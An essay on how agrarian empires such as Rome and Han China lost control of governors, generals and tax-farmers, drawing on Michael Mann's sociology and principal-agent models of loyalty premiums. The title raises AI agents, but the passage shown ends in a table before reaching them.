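# Why agrarian empires lost control of their distant officials, and whether AI agents would change that

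## Agrarian empires and the terms for describing their power

An agrarian empire is a large state that depends on farming and has a single ruler at its centre. Rome under its emperors and China under the Han and later dynasties are the best-known examples. The sociologist Michael Mann (1977), in *States, Ancient and Modern*, estimated that about ninety percent of the population in both worked the land at or just above subsistence. Households ate most of what they grew. Soldiers, officials and the court lived on the small remainder, which reached them mainly as tax and less often as rent. Trade gave a ruler much less to tax. When the emperor Constantine put a new tax on city trade in the fourth century, it brought in perhaps five percent of what the land tax did, though Mann warns that the calculation may be inaccurate.

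Above the peasants stood a tiny elite, almost all of it living in towns, whose members could read and who held offices, land or both. The historian Keith Hopkins, whose figures Mann uses, put a Roman senator's income at 2,000 times that of a peasant family at subsistence. Chinese had separate words for the *shih*, men trained to serve a ruler, and the *min*, the people they ruled. Emperors had to recruit their officials mostly from this small elite, since few others could read an order or keep an account. Many of its members had estates and relatives of their own to look after. According to the sinologist Wolfram Eberhard, some members of a Chinese gentry family managed land while others studied or went into politics.

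### The four sources of power

The terms for describing power in such states come mostly from a later and much longer work, Mann's *The sources of social power* (1986). Its first volume follows the history of power from the Neolithic to the eve of the Industrial Revolution, and three further volumes continue it to 2011. The historian Chris Wickham (1988), in *Historical Materialism, Historical Sociology*, thought that most historians and sociologists needed to take the first volume into account. Specialists have since borrowed from it. For example, Wang Xianhua, in *State and Empire in Early Mesopotamia*, proposed using Mann's method to better understand the region where the first empires arose.

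Mann starts from the claim that people belong to several networks of power at once, and that the edges of these networks rarely coincide, so a society is not one thing with a single boundary. An imperial governor, for example, holds a place in the emperor's hierarchy but also belongs to a landowning family and perhaps to a circle of army officers, and each of these groups can ask something different of him.

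Mann sorts the networks by four sources of power. Ideological power comes from control over meaning, norms and ritual. The Chinese emperor, for example, ruled as the Son of Heaven and therefore, in principle, owned all of China. Economic power comes from control over how people produce, exchange and consume. Landlords in both empires had much of it because they generally controlled the draught animals, the mills and the local irrigation. Military power is the organisation of concentrated, lethal violence, as in the Roman legions. Political power is the regulation of a territory from a centre through law and routine administration, such as China's uniform calendar and standard weights and measures.

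Three of Mann's four sources of power were already familiar to sociologists, but his separation of military from political power was new and disputed. Perry Anderson, a Marxist historian, objected that a state has no power peculiar to itself, only a mixture of force and belief. In his preface to the 2012 edition, Mann answered that the same could be said of landlords, and that states, once they exist, shape social life in ways that the other sources do not account for. He also pointed to military coups and to the many armed forces that no state organised. The separation seems worth keeping for the study of empires. An emperor's right to dismiss a general was political power, but the general could keep his military power, his hold over his soldiers, even after he was dismissed.

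### Despotic and infrastructural power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) distinguishes two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruler and his circle may take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into its subjects' lives and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Schroeder, in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Mann, describes the first as power "over" society and the second as power "through" it.

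The Roman and Chinese emperors had almost unlimited despotic power. Mann compares them to Lewis Carroll's Queen of Hearts, whom he calls the Red Queen. She shouts "off with his head" and gets her way, but has trouble reaching a victim who is out of sight. A modern democratic government cannot execute a critic on a whim, but it can tax nearly everyone's income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and enforce a decision almost anywhere in its territory within the day.

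Infrastructural power relies on ordinary techniques: a division of labour among the branches of the state, writing, coinage with standard weights and measures, and fast transport for messages, goods and people. None of these is exclusive to the state, and merchants and landlords can also use writing and coins.

Since a state may have much or little of either power, there are four combinations:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
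|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal | Bureaucratic |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial | Authoritarian |

Real states only approximate these types. The medieval European kingdom comes close to the feudal type, because its king governed largely through magnates, clergy and towns that ran their own affairs and helped him by contract. An imperial state has its own governing agents, but they can do little in the provinces without help from other powerful groups. Mann places the Akkadian, Egyptian, Assyrian, Persian and Roman states here. He calls today's capitalist democracies bureaucratic because the machinery of the state is strong but groups outside it set its goals. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended towards the authoritarian type, in which the ruler has both kinds of power and rivals cannot escape the state's reach.

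Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, most sharply in the industrial age. Despotic power has risen and fallen without a clear trend. An ancient emperor could therefore have more authority over the person in front of him than a modern president has, but far less over a farm three weeks' ride away.

Taxing a village is harder than killing a courtier, which takes only one order and a soldier in the room. To collect the tax, someone has to know who farms which field and what it yields, and has to come every year after the harvest, before the grain is gone, and take the proceeds away. The peasant possesses the land, the tools and the crop, so anyone who wants a share has to keep taking active steps to get it, as Mann observed in 1977 while discussing Marx.

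A local landlord could take part of his share in exchange for things that peasants needed, such as the use of an ox or a mill. The emperor supplied order, sound coin and passable roads, which also benefited peasants, but an official could hardly withhold them from a single village that had not paid. An emperor who needed taxes therefore needed landlords too. Booty from a cheap and successful war could free him from this dependence for a while, but he first needed taxes to raise the army.

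Armies gave rulers only limited control over distant territory. Mann distinguishes two ranges of military control. Near the garrisons and along the main routes, troops could govern daily behaviour. Much further out, the fear of a punitive expedition could secure tribute and ritual submission and prevent open revolt. But an expedition could not assess fields or collect a regular tax, and beyond a certain distance a commander needed deals with local allies even to feed his men. Mann concludes that even the grandest despots ruled through local notables, and he calls their empires "territorially federal".

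Karl Wittfogel attributed more power to imperial states. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), he argued that large irrigation works required a centralised despotism, and he described the Chinese state as stronger than society. Eberhard replied that China had its imperial structure before it expanded into the regions of large-scale irrigation, and that local authorities were as likely as central ones to develop the waterworks. He thought the gentry ran the country and emperors had despotic power only for very short periods. Mann takes a position between them, which looks more defensible. Landowners got inside the Chinese bureaucracy, yet they and the emperors kept fighting over armies and tax offices for centuries, which would be odd if either side had fully controlled the state.

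### What an empire of domination is

Mann calls the states discussed here "empires of domination", meaning large states that a ruler builds by conquest and holds by military force, with limited reach into everyday life. They belong in the imperial corner of the table, but Mann's term also covers how they formed. In *The first empires of domination* (2013), the online edition of the fifth chapter of his 1986 book, Mann credits the earliest ones to "marcher lords", rulers from the borderlands of an older civilisation who had a military advantage over its centre. Conquest moved wealth from losers to winners, but it could also raise total output through what Mann calls compulsory cooperation, the forced labour, taxation and order that exploit people while making them produce more.

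The closest alternative to an empire was a league of city-states. The Phoenicians and the Greeks shared much of their culture and traded over long distances, but for most purposes each city governed itself. Mann calls such a region a multi-power-actor civilisation and reads much of ancient history as alternating between that form and the empire of domination. A small city's magistrates worked within sight of the people they answered to, unlike an emperor's governors.

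A feudal kingdom also covered a wide territory, but its king had given up most claims to run it. In the twelfth century even the strongest European states, on Mann's estimate, absorbed less than two percent of what their economies produced. They could raise at most 10,000 to 20,000 men, sometimes for only thirty days. A baron held his land by right and owed specified services for it, whereas an emperor appointed his provincial governors and could in principle replace them. But a governor could easily become something like a baron, even while keeping his title, by passing his province to his son without permission.

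The modern nation-state has greater reach. In 1984, Mann judged that the Soviet Union could control its provincial agents, and so its provinces, in a way that had been "flatly impossible for any previous state". He left open whether industrial technology had ended the old pattern for good.

### Governors, generals and tax-farmers

A ruler could not be in every province, so he had to act through other people. Three roles recur in the history of empires. A governor ran a province, where he judged disputes, kept order and made sure taxes came in. A general commanded troops, often on a distant frontier, and had much influence over how they were fed and when they were paid. A tax-farmer was a private contractor who paid the state an agreed sum for the right to collect a tax and kept whatever he collected above that sum.

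Suppose that a tax-farmer bids 100 talents of silver for a province and collects 130. The treasury receives its 100, perhaps in advance, and the contractor keeps the other 30, less his costs. The ruler gets predictable revenue without running a tax administration, which he may not have been able to staff. But he does not learn how much the province could really pay, and the contractor has every reason not to tell him. The contractor also keeps each extra talent he squeezes out of the peasants, while the ruler mostly has to deal with any unrest that may follow.

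Mann, drawing on the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt, thought that choosing among such arrangements was the main business of politics in most pre-industrial states. The questions included whether the army should be a professional force or a levy brought by lords, and whether the centre should appoint officials without tenure, let them pass their offices to their heirs, or leave tax collection to local contractors. The answers determined how much grain reached the ruler and whether the army would obey his orders to march. They may have mattered less to peasants, who lost grain under every arrangement.

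Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The agent has his own interests and knows things the principal does not, and the combination causes problems. If the agent wanted exactly what the principal wanted, his extra knowledge would do little harm. If the principal could see everything, he could pay or punish even a selfish agent for what he actually did. A governor knew better than the emperor did how good the harvest had been, a general knew better which officers the troops would follow, and either man might use that knowledge in ways the emperor would not have liked.

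Many officials cheated the emperor but remained his agents. A governor who skims taxes but goes home when recalled is corrupt, and an empire can survive many such officials. Local autonomy is more serious. An official has it when he keeps his revenue, troops or office without needing the centre's consent, though he may still receive the emperor's orders and reply politely. Mann wrote that the agents of conquering states continually "disappear" in this way into the society around them, taking land, booty and tax revenue with them.

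Most of these officials owed their positions to a ruler who could have had any one of them killed if he had been able to capture him. Why did rulers so often lose control of such people? Would a different kind of agent, with no estates, family or followers to provide for, have stayed loyal?

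## Distance, supervision and the price of loyalty

A ruler's control over his officials depended partly on how soon he could learn what they were doing and send someone to stop them, which took weeks or months in a large agrarian empire. It also depended on what an official stood to lose by cheating. A ruler who seldom caught anyone had to make that loss very large, and this was expensive.

### How far armies, officials and grain could travel

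Owen Lattimore, a historian of relations between China and the Mongols, compared the distances over which military action, civil administration and economic exchange could extend. Mann adopted his scheme in 1977. Armies had the longest reach. A ruler could send one well beyond his frontiers to raid or exact tribute, but he could conquer and keep land only over a somewhat shorter distance. Civil administration had a shorter reach than armies, and even within its limits it was often a series of similar regional administrations that lost contact with one another during civil wars. Economic exchange connected the smallest area, at most a region and sometimes only a few villages around a market.

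Mann offers this as a plausible argument, not a proof, because the evidence on how early empires formed is very thin, but the transport figures he collected fit it. A peasant could reasonably carry goods four or five miles to sell. Lattimore calculated that animals hauling fodder overland in China would have eaten the whole load within 100 miles. For Rome, Mann cites the emperor Diocletian's edict on maximum prices, which implies that a 1,200-pound wagonload of wheat doubled in price over 300 miles. When Antioch, the second city of the Roman East, suffered a famine in 362–363, grain came from two Syrian districts only 50 and 100 miles away, and only because the emperor Julian and his army forced the shipments.

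Moving grain by ship was much cheaper than moving it overland, so Egypt could supply the city of Rome, but an inland province at the same distance could not have done so. In such a province, the emperor had to take his taxes in coin or let someone, usually the local governor or general, use the grain near where it grew.

Armies had the same difficulty. A pack animal carried about 250 pounds and ate about 20 pounds of fodder a day, according to History of War's *Defence Logistics in Military History*, which draws on the historian Donald Engels. Without grazing, an animal carrying only fodder would eat its whole load in less than two weeks. At fifteen miles a day, it could walk a little over 90 miles out and the same distance back in that time, but would deliver nothing. Alexander the Great's initial force of about 65,000 men needed 195,000 pounds of food a day, and nearly twice that weight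 in forage for the animals. The food alone would fill more than 160 wagons carrying 1,200 pounds each.

Mann used such calculations to estimate in 1984 that Near Eastern armies before Alexander could march 60 to 75 miles without outside supplies. Alexander and the Romans may have extended this range to nearly 100 miles, where it stayed until the eighteenth century. Armies that went much further needed ships, depots or cooperative locals on the way. On his return from India, Alexander gathered four months' food for his fleet to carry along the coast, but the monsoon kept the ships from sailing and, according to History of War, he lost three-quarters of his army in the desert.

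### A revolt 1,500 miles away

The longest Persian royal road ran about 1,500 miles, from Sardis in the west to the capital at Susa. Suppose a governor at the far end of such a road stops sending taxes and declares himself king. If messengers average 50 miles a day, the ruler hears of the revolt after 30 days, though a relay with fresh horses and riders could carry urgent news faster. If he has an army ready to leave at once and it marches 15 miles a day, it needs another 100 days to arrive, which gives the rebel about 130 days before he faces troops from the capital.

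Fifteen miles a day is a fair average for a march, and *Appendix D*, a wargame designer's table of historical movement rates, gives the same figure for the whole Macedonian army. But a large army could be slower. The historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, treats marching as a limit on an army's size as well as its speed, since thousands of people and animals have to share one road. *acoup logistics* (2024), a reader's notes on his essays, gives 15 to 17.5 miles a day for 20,000 soldiers with mules, about 11 to 15 if they bring wagons instead, and only 6.75 to 10 for 40,000 soldiers with mules. The notes also allow one day of rest a week, which would turn the 130 days into about 146. A ruler who doubled his army to be surer of winning might have to wait at least 150 days for the march alone.

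An army that could go 100 miles on what it carried would also have to restock about fourteen times. The granaries along the road were in provinces that other governors ran, and the ruler had to hope those governors were still loyal.

Doubling the messengers' speed saves only 15 days out of 130. Keeping troops near the trouble saves much more. Suppose a garrison stands on the same road, 300 miles short of the rebel province. The news still takes 30 days to reach the capital, the ruler's order takes 24 days to reach the garrison, and the troops march for 20 days, so they arrive on day 74. If the garrison's commander may act without waiting for an order, he hears the news after six days and arrives on day 26. That cuts the original 130-day delay by four-fifths, but it also puts an army far from the capital under a man who may march when he thinks fit.

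In quieter times the ruler had to supervise by letter, and a question and its answer took 60 days over the same distance. If he asked why revenue had fallen, heard that the harvest was bad and then asked which districts had suffered, he would wait four months in all for the second answer. The Roman emperors maintained a vast state transport service, the *cursus publicus*, with staging posts along the roads. According to Mann, praetorian prefects and provincial governors managed it, so the emperor relied on his governors to help run the service that brought him news about them.

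### The price of an honest official

A ruler could hear of a revolt within a month, because everyone notices one, but might never learn that a governor was under-reporting the land tax. Economists have a simple way to work out what it costs to keep an agent honest when cheating is this hard to detect.

Suppose an official's post pays him a premium *w* each year over his best alternative. In any year he can steal *b*. If he does, the ruler catches and dismisses him with probability *p*. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about the future. With δ = 0.9, he values 100 talents next year as much as 90 now.

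An official who stays honest and keeps his post receives *w* this year, a premium worth δ*w* to him next year, δ²*w* the year after, and so on. The sum is *w*/(1−δ), which is the value of the office to him. If he steals, he gains *b* now and runs a risk *p* of losing the office from next year onwards. That loss is worth δ*w*/(1−δ) to him today. He stays honest if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

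*p*δ*w*/(1−δ) ≥ *b*

Solving for the premium gives:

*w* ≥ *b*(1−δ)/(*p*δ)

With *b* = 100 and δ = 0.9, the ruler has to pay the following:

| Chance that a theft leads to dismissal (*p*) | Yearly premium (*w*) | Value of the office to its holder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 222 |
| 0.25 | 44 | 444 |
| 0.1 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 0.05 | 222 | 2,222 |

A ruler with a 50% chance of catching an official who steals can keep him honest by paying him 22 talents a year. If the chance is only 5%, the ruler must pay him 222 talents a year, more than twice what the official could steal.

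Slow communication raises the premium only slightly, as long as the official who steals is eventually caught. If his dismissal reaches him 130 days later than it otherwise would, the premium at *p* = 0.5 rises from about 22 to about 23, not counting what he steals in the meantime. Distance therefore raises the premium mostly by reducing the chance that the ruler ever finds out. The delay itself is mainly a problem during revolts.

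The ruler's mistakes also raise the premium needed to keep officials honest. Suppose he sometimes takes a bad harvest for theft and dismisses one honest official in ten each year. Honesty now protects the official less, and the office is worth less to him because he may lose it anyway. At *p* = 0.5, the necessary premium rises from 22 to about 53. An insecure throne raises the premium too. If each year there is a one in five chance that a new emperor will remove the old one's appointees, δ falls in effect from 0.9 to 0.72, and the premium rises from 22 to about 78. Rotating officials can also make them greedier, unless they expect the next post to be as good as the last.

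An emperor could lower the premium by threatening to execute officials who steal. If an official regards the punishment as equal to losing 1,000 talents, on top of losing his office, the premium at *p* = 0.05 falls from 222 to 122. A punishment he dreads more than losing 2,222 talents would make the premium unnecessary. But the ruler has to catch him first, and an official who expects to be executed because of a rival's report has good reason to flee or rebel before the soldiers come. An honest candidate would also want more pay for a post in which a false accusation could get him executed.

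Nobody knows what *p* was for a Roman or Chinese governor, so we cannot use these sums to work out what an emperor should have paid. They also leave out duty, religion and pride, which must have kept some officials honest for less. But they show fairly robustly that the premium rises as officials become harder to catch, so that an official who is ten times harder to catch needs a premium ten times as large.

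### When the ruler could not pay

At *p* = 0.05, a ruler has to spend 222 talents to prevent a theft of 100, so he does better to let the official steal. If the treasury loses exactly what the thief gains, paying for honesty is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 0.11. Theft often cost the treasury more than the thief gained, for instance when an official took a small bribe to let a landlord off a large tax, and then the ruler should have been willing to pay more to prevent it. But there must have been a limit to what he would pay, and he probably reached it sooner in distant provinces.

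Suppose a province yields 300 talents. The ruler keeps 78 if he pays an honest governor a premium of 222, and 200 if the governor is a thief who takes 100. The ruler might reasonably offer to stop sending auditors if the governor sends him 200 talents every year and keeps the rest. The ruler would save the auditors' pay. The governor could stop hiding what he takes and would have a reason to make the province more productive.

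This is local autonomy by agreement, and the ruler will find it hard to take back. When he wants 220 talents a few years later, he no longer has anyone who knows what the province yields, and the governor has had time to spend his surplus on people who will support him.

The ruler can still threaten to send troops. In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, Padró i Miquel and Yared model a government that relies on an agent to prevent riots, crime or tax evasion because he is better placed to do it. The government may intervene by force, but force harms both sides, and the government cannot commit itself to future actions. An emperor was in much the same position. If a governor sent 50 talents too little and an expedition cost 400, marching made sense only as a warning to the other governors. A careful governor could therefore keep back a little more each year without provoking an expedition.

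A ruler could also reduce the need for supervision by selling the right to collect a tax for a fixed rent. To pay a collector a wage sensibly, he had to know how hard the man worked, and to pay him a share of the proceeds, how much he had collected. To set the rent, he needed only a rough idea of what the tax could yield, and if several informed contractors bid against one another, their bids would give him that.

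*Markets and Hierarchies in Early Modern Tax Systems*, by the sociologist Edgar Kiser (1994), applies this kind of reasoning to early modern Europe. It treats the ruler as a principal and the tax collector as his agent, and the choice between contractors and salaried officials as a choice between a market and a hierarchy. On this view, tax-farming was a sensible response to expensive supervision. It should also have suited customs duties better than land taxes. An inspector can easily count fields because they don't move, but customs revenue changes with every ship, and a contractor at the harbour has a strong reason to watch them all.

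### Hidden revenue

Governors, generals and tax-farmers tempted the ruler into different mistakes. With a governor, the main difficulty was distinguishing theft from bad luck. If a province that usually sent 100 talents sent only 60, the ruler couldn't tell from the amount whether locusts had eaten the crops or the governor had kept the money.

The ruler could also post more officials in the province to watch the governor. Darius I of Persia divided his empire into twenty regions, and History of War reports that each had a governor, a general and a secretary of state. The Han emperors sent inspectors. If two officials each have an independent one-in-twenty chance of exposing a thief, *p* almost doubles and the premium falls from 222 to about 114. But the extra officials must also be paid, and their chances of exposing theft are no longer independent if they agree to share the money, as when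 a governor who can steal 100 talents offers a secretary 20.

Even a ruler who had proof of an official's theft might not punish him. In *Local agency costs of political centralization*, Myerson (2021) finds that an autocrat may prefer to keep a local official who diverts money from public services, as long as the official passes some of it up to him. The autocrat cares about better services only when residents respond to bad ones by cutting back the investments he taxes. Residents suffer from the theft at once and would dismiss the official if they could. Myerson therefore concludes that local government serves residents only if they have some power of their own to punish officials.

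This affects the premium because *p* is the chance of dismissal, and a ruler may not want to dismiss everyone he catches. A governor could also lower *p* by sending generous presents to court.

### Why generals were harder to hold than governors

Like a governor, a general could steal from the state, for example by taking rations or drawing pay for dead soldiers. He could also refuse to leave when dismissed. A ruler could send troops to remove a civilian governor, but the troops nearest to a dismissed general were often his own.

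Suppose a general has one chance in five of taking the throne, values it at 10,000 talents, and gets nothing if he fails. The gamble is worth 2,000 talents to him. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, an office is worth the same if it carries a premium of 200 talents a year, so with any smaller premium he gains more by revolting. Better auditing does not reduce the premium he must be paid, since he is not trying to hide, and a spy helps only if he discovers the plot early enough to stop it.

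In ordinary agency models, the agent may cheat the principal but cannot replace him. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, describes a model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him through a palace or military coup. This seems the right starting point for analyzing generals. It also explains why a ruler might avoid useful measures. Splitting an army among four commanders lowers each man's chance of taking the throne but makes an invasion harder to stop, and a general who wins a major war for the emperor also becomes a greater threat to him.

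Revolt was a particular danger when a general was recalled. A general who expected to keep his command risked many more years of good pay by revolting, while one who had just been dismissed risked only whatever awaited him at home. If that was a trial, he might revolt even with a poor chance of success, though he might go willingly if he expected a quiet life on his estate. He would also still have had his army with him when the letter of dismissal arrived.

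### How tax-farmers gained permanent rights

A tax-farmer had much less to hide from the ruler, because his contract let him keep the surplus and the loss fell mostly on the taxpayers. A contractor with a one-year lease has little reason to care what the village can pay next year. If he can squeeze out an extra 30 talents by taking seed grain and plough oxen, and this lowers the yield by 10 talents in every later year, he gains 30 and loses nothing. Someone who expects to hold the tax permanently would leave the grain and oxen alone, because with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 the later losses are worth 90 talents today.

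A ruler who noticed his villages emptying therefore had a good reason to grant longer leases. Longer leases also brought in more money in advance, which mattered to a ruler about to go to war. But a contractor who held a tax for life knew it better than any rival bidder or treasury clerk, and he could spend decades making friends in the district. His son was then the obvious successor. The Roman Republic, by contrast, leased out its tax collection to companies for short terms.

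The Ottoman Empire relied heavily on contractors to collect its taxes. According to Altay's *A Theoretical Assessment of Commitment Problems in Tax-Farming Contracts* (2023), the state used auctions to limit its agency problems instead of building efficient monitoring as Western European states did. Auctions let it manage without much monitoring for a time, but left it with few people who could have replaced the contractors. In 1695 the treasury began to sell tax farms for the buyer's lifetime in return for a large advance payment, and many holders kept them in the family.

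France shows that tax farming need not end this way. Balla and Johnson compare it with the Ottoman Empire, which also used tax farms extensively in the sixteenth century. Fiscal pressure made the contractors' property rights uncertain in both countries, since a ruler short of cash is tempted to break his contracts, but their institutions then developed differently. In France, the crown had auctioned many small farms separately, but one large company, the General Farms, replaced them and also lent the crown money. The French king's dependence on financiers close at hand was a bigger problem for him than losing control of contractors in distant provinces.

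### Whether officials could trust the ruler

The argument so far assumes that the ruler keeps his promises. But the premium works only if the official believes it will keep coming, and an absolute ruler could stop it whenever he liked. At *p* = 0.05, the official has to believe his office is worth 2,222 talents to him, which is more than he could steal in 22 years. If he trusts the ruler to provide no more than 1,000 talents, the ruler cannot buy his honesty at any *p* below about 0.11, however full the treasury is.

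A leader who has won power with other people's help is tempted to deny them their reward. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) analyses this problem with a game-theoretic model in which leaders compete for power. Supporters foresee the temptation, so an absolute leader whom no third party can judge attracts only limited support. He does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down, because he is then less free to cheat them and they have more reason to fight for him.

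*Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* (Myerson 2015) applies the idea to provincial governors. A prince has to deter his governors from rebellion and hidden corruption, either of which can cause a damaging crisis. To do so, he has to give them moral-hazard rents, which are rewards beyond what would be needed if he could see everything they did. The premium *w* is a simple example. Myerson works out how a prince would minimize the expected cost of these rents over time.

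His main answer is that the prince should postpone a governor's rewards for good performance, up to the largest debt that people trust the prince to pay. A reward due in ten years gives the governor a reason to behave until then. Postponement also gives the prince a reason to keep an old governor to whom he owes a great deal. That governor already has something to lose, whereas a new appointee has no claims on the prince and would have to be given some.

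Myerson advises the prince to leave dismissal partly to chance when a governor performs badly. A governor who knows that a crisis in his province means certain dismissal may as well rebel once one begins, but he may prefer to wait for the verdict if he has a fair chance of keeping his post. When corruption does little harm, it can even be efficient to forgive the losses of governors to whom the prince owes little.

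When an office falls vacant, the prince can sell it again, and an office worth 2,222 talents to its holder should fetch a high price. He would therefore profit from finding a loyal governor guilty. Governors who expect this will not value their future rewards very highly, so those rewards will do less to keep them loyal. Myerson therefore argues that some institution has to monitor the prince's decisions to dismiss high officials. He derives constitutional limits on monarchs from the monarch's own interest in cheap and loyal service, without assuming that anyone forced the limits on him.

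The same idea appears in Myerson's *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), which compares the leadership of a large state to a community that specialises in keeping trust among its members. A governor who had grown up at court and hoped to return there could expect others at court to remember what the emperor had promised him, while an official whom nobody there knew could rely only on the emperor's word.

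These models cannot show how often real emperors reasoned this way, but they suggest that officials can become powerful even under a careful and capable ruler. In the 2015 model, a prince who makes no mistakes and only tries to keep his costs down can end up with an entrenched aristocracy, whose members rarely leave office and have large claims on him. By then he can remove one of them only with the consent of the others, who hold the same kind of claim and have good reason to worry about their own.

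## Mann's account of the cycle, and the case of Akkad

A ruler who made a bad bargain with one governor could lose a province, but Mann wanted to explain why whole empires, including the successful ones, kept losing their hold on their territory. He argues that conquerors grew strong partly by making the societies they ruled more productive and better organised, and then could not keep the new wealth and skills to themselves.

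### Four strategies of rule

Mann (2012), in *Revitalized empires of domination*, names four strategies an ancient ruler could use to hold what he had conquered. He could rule through the defeated elites or through his army. To get more power than either allowed, he could combine compulsory cooperation with the beginnings of a shared culture among the upper classes of different regions. He could use all four at once in different provinces.

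A conqueror who ruled through defeated elites needed few men of his own. A beaten king kept his place, swore loyalty and sent tribute. He already knew who farmed which field, and his people were used to obeying him. In his 1977 article, Mann gives the example of the Sha-To, who conquered and ruled China in the tenth century with only 10,000 soldiers. He adds that the Mongols usually had to keep China's existing officials in order to rule. But the beaten king also kept most of what he needed for a rebellion, including his followers and his standing with the local gods. He could stop sending tribute when the conqueror died or the conqueror's army was busy elsewhere.

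A ruler who distrusted the old elites could replace them with his own officers, who owed their positions to him and had garrisons to punish disobedience the same day. But garrisons were expensive to feed, and the obvious solution was to give the officers land to live off. An officer with an estate had a harvest and sons to look after, so his interests were no longer only the ruler's. He was also harder to control, because the ruler could simply withhold wages but might need other soldiers to take back an estate.

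Land grants also use up a ruler's land if families keep the estates. Suppose a ruler supports 100 officers with 100 estates, and five officers die or retire each year. If their estates return to him, he can give them to the five replacements and needs no more. If half the estates pass to sons who do not serve, he needs another 25 every ten years, and after 40 years he will have given away a second hundred. Conquest can supply these estates for a while. When it stops, he must either find another way to pay new officers or take land from the families of the old ones.

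Compulsory cooperation could bring in more revenue without making the subjects poorer, because it increased the taxable wealth. But the ruler relied on other people to manage much of the new wealth, and the methods that helped produce it, such as better accounts and standard weights, were easy to copy.

A shared upper-class culture reduced the need for force. Provincial notables who spoke the ruler's language, honoured his gods and married into his officials' families had something to lose if the empire broke up. But the same culture helped them deal with one another without the ruler. A governor could find allies in a distant province more easily if its leading families shared his education. Notables might also be more loyal to their class than to any particular king, in which case a usurper with the right background could take the throne without much resistance from them.

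A province could also influence its governor. One who spent twenty years there might marry locally, buy land and come to share his neighbours' interests, which people often call "going native". Mann's term "disappear" is broader because it also covers an officer who took his booty and retired, whether or not he felt any attachment to the place.

### How conquest could raise output

The Victorian sociologist Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "compulsory cooperation", divided societies into "militant" ones, organised like an army, and "industrial" ones, organised around exchange. Mann thought that Spencer had exaggerated both the despotism of militant societies and the freedom of industrial ones. He also noticed that Spencer had never made clear whether militant societies became richer, and argued that they did.

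Mann's account starts with small city-states that already have a storehouse, clerks and enough surplus to feed some men who do not farm. If one city attacks its neighbours, its commander can use the storehouse and clerks to supply an army. War requires quick decisions by one person, who usually also divides the booty. A commander who wins therefore depends less on the people who sent him to fight.

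His troops then make the conquered region safer. Bandits, who consume without producing, become rarer, and strangers can trade with less fear of robbery. Hopkins observed that Roman merchant ships were far larger and more vulnerable than those of earlier, more troubled times, so their owners must have expected fairly safe seas. Lattimore described the opposite in early twentieth-century China, where imperial authority broke down, the salt trade dried up, and people became malnourished.

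The conqueror can also make people work harder. With ancient tools, producing more usually took more effort, and force was the easiest way to get it. Guards could watch workers who were close together, as in mines or on irrigation canals, building sites and large estates, but not every family on its own plot. A central command needed fewer soldiers for this than many separate lords would have, since it could send the same troops wherever trouble broke out.

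Soldiers and officials need food and clothes, so the ruler's spending gives farmers and craftsmen new customers. Mann calls this "military Keynesianism", after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who argued that government spending could raise total income by more than the sum spent. Suppose the ruler pays his soldiers 100 talents. They spend 50 with local craftsmen, who spend 25 with farmers, and so on, until total income has risen by almost 200. If he raised the 100 talents by taxing the same farmers and craftsmen, the tax cancels much of this effect. Mann's argument therefore works best if some land and labour would otherwise have been idle, or if peasants worked more to pay the tax.

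Once output has risen, landowners and merchants have reason to want the state to continue, because although they lose something to the ruler, they gain from safe roads and obedient labourers. The ruler, however, can concentrate his resources. Suppose ten regional groups each control eight units of men and money, and he controls 20. Together they have four times his strength, but he can bring all 20 units against any one of them. Mann sums up the sequence as "First function, then exploitation". Powerful groups give the centre resources because a strong centre is useful to them, and later find that they can no longer control it.

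Marx mocked the economist Frédéric Bastiat for supposing that the Greeks and Romans lived by plunder alone, since somebody has to produce goods before anybody can steal them. Mann accepts this but thinks that the kind of warfare that led to lasting empires also increased production. Most of his evidence is Roman. At its height the empire supported a larger population than Europe would have for 700 years after its fall. Labourers under Diocletian seem to have had more left to spend after buying food than labourers in sixteenth-century England did. When the emperor Justinian reconquered Italy, people welcomed him as a liberator, even though he taxed peasants who owned their land at a third of their gross produce.

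This is reasonable evidence that peasants were better off inside the empire than outside it, but weaker evidence that force was the cause. The Phoenicians and Greeks also prospered, with less central compulsion, and peace might have brought much of the benefit without forced labour. Mann emphasises that peasants lived so close to subsistence that a modest increase in taxes or conscription could cancel all their gains.

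### How state property became private

The ruler now has more revenue and more to lose. In 1984 Mann listed what conquering states tended to lose: booty, land grants to military lieutenants, the profits of office, taxes, literacy and coinage. Each began as state property and later became private, by which Mann means hidden from the state.

Mann attributes this to the short reach of armies, which left rulers dependent on local allies. Each time a ruler conquered a new province, he had to entrust more property to people he could not see.

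Mann's list contains two different kinds of loss. When a general kept an estate or booty, or withheld taxes, the ruler no longer had them, and an honest general would have prevented the loss. But when a merchant learned to write, the ruler lost only his monopoly on writing, which could happen even if his scribes were loyal. Even a ruler with entirely faithful officials would therefore have faced better organised subjects after a few generations. Whether that weakened him would have depended on how much his own organisation had improved.

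Mann concludes from this that successful despotic states normally helped to create great private landowners, because the estates that a state handed out or lost became the basis of private fortunes. This differs from the common view that such landowners grew up independently of the state and then limited it. A landlord who resisted the emperor's tax collectors might well have owed his land to an ancestor who served an earlier emperor.

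### Dialectic and oscillation

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, and the political scientist John Kautsky described agrarian history as an oscillation in which a strong ruler centralises power, his lieutenants turn themselves into feudal lords, and another strong ruler starts again. Mann agreed that power moved back and forth, but he called the process a dialectic, a philosophical term for a development in which something produces its own opposite and the conflict between them leads to something new. In Mann's version, the despotic state produces powerful private groups, which keep and develop the techniques they took from it. The next ruler therefore starts with a more capable society than the previous ruler did.

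Some invented figures show the difference. Capacity here means everything a society can organise, including its trade, its armies and its record-keeping.

| | Society's total capacity | Part the ruler controls |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first conquest | 100 | 10 |
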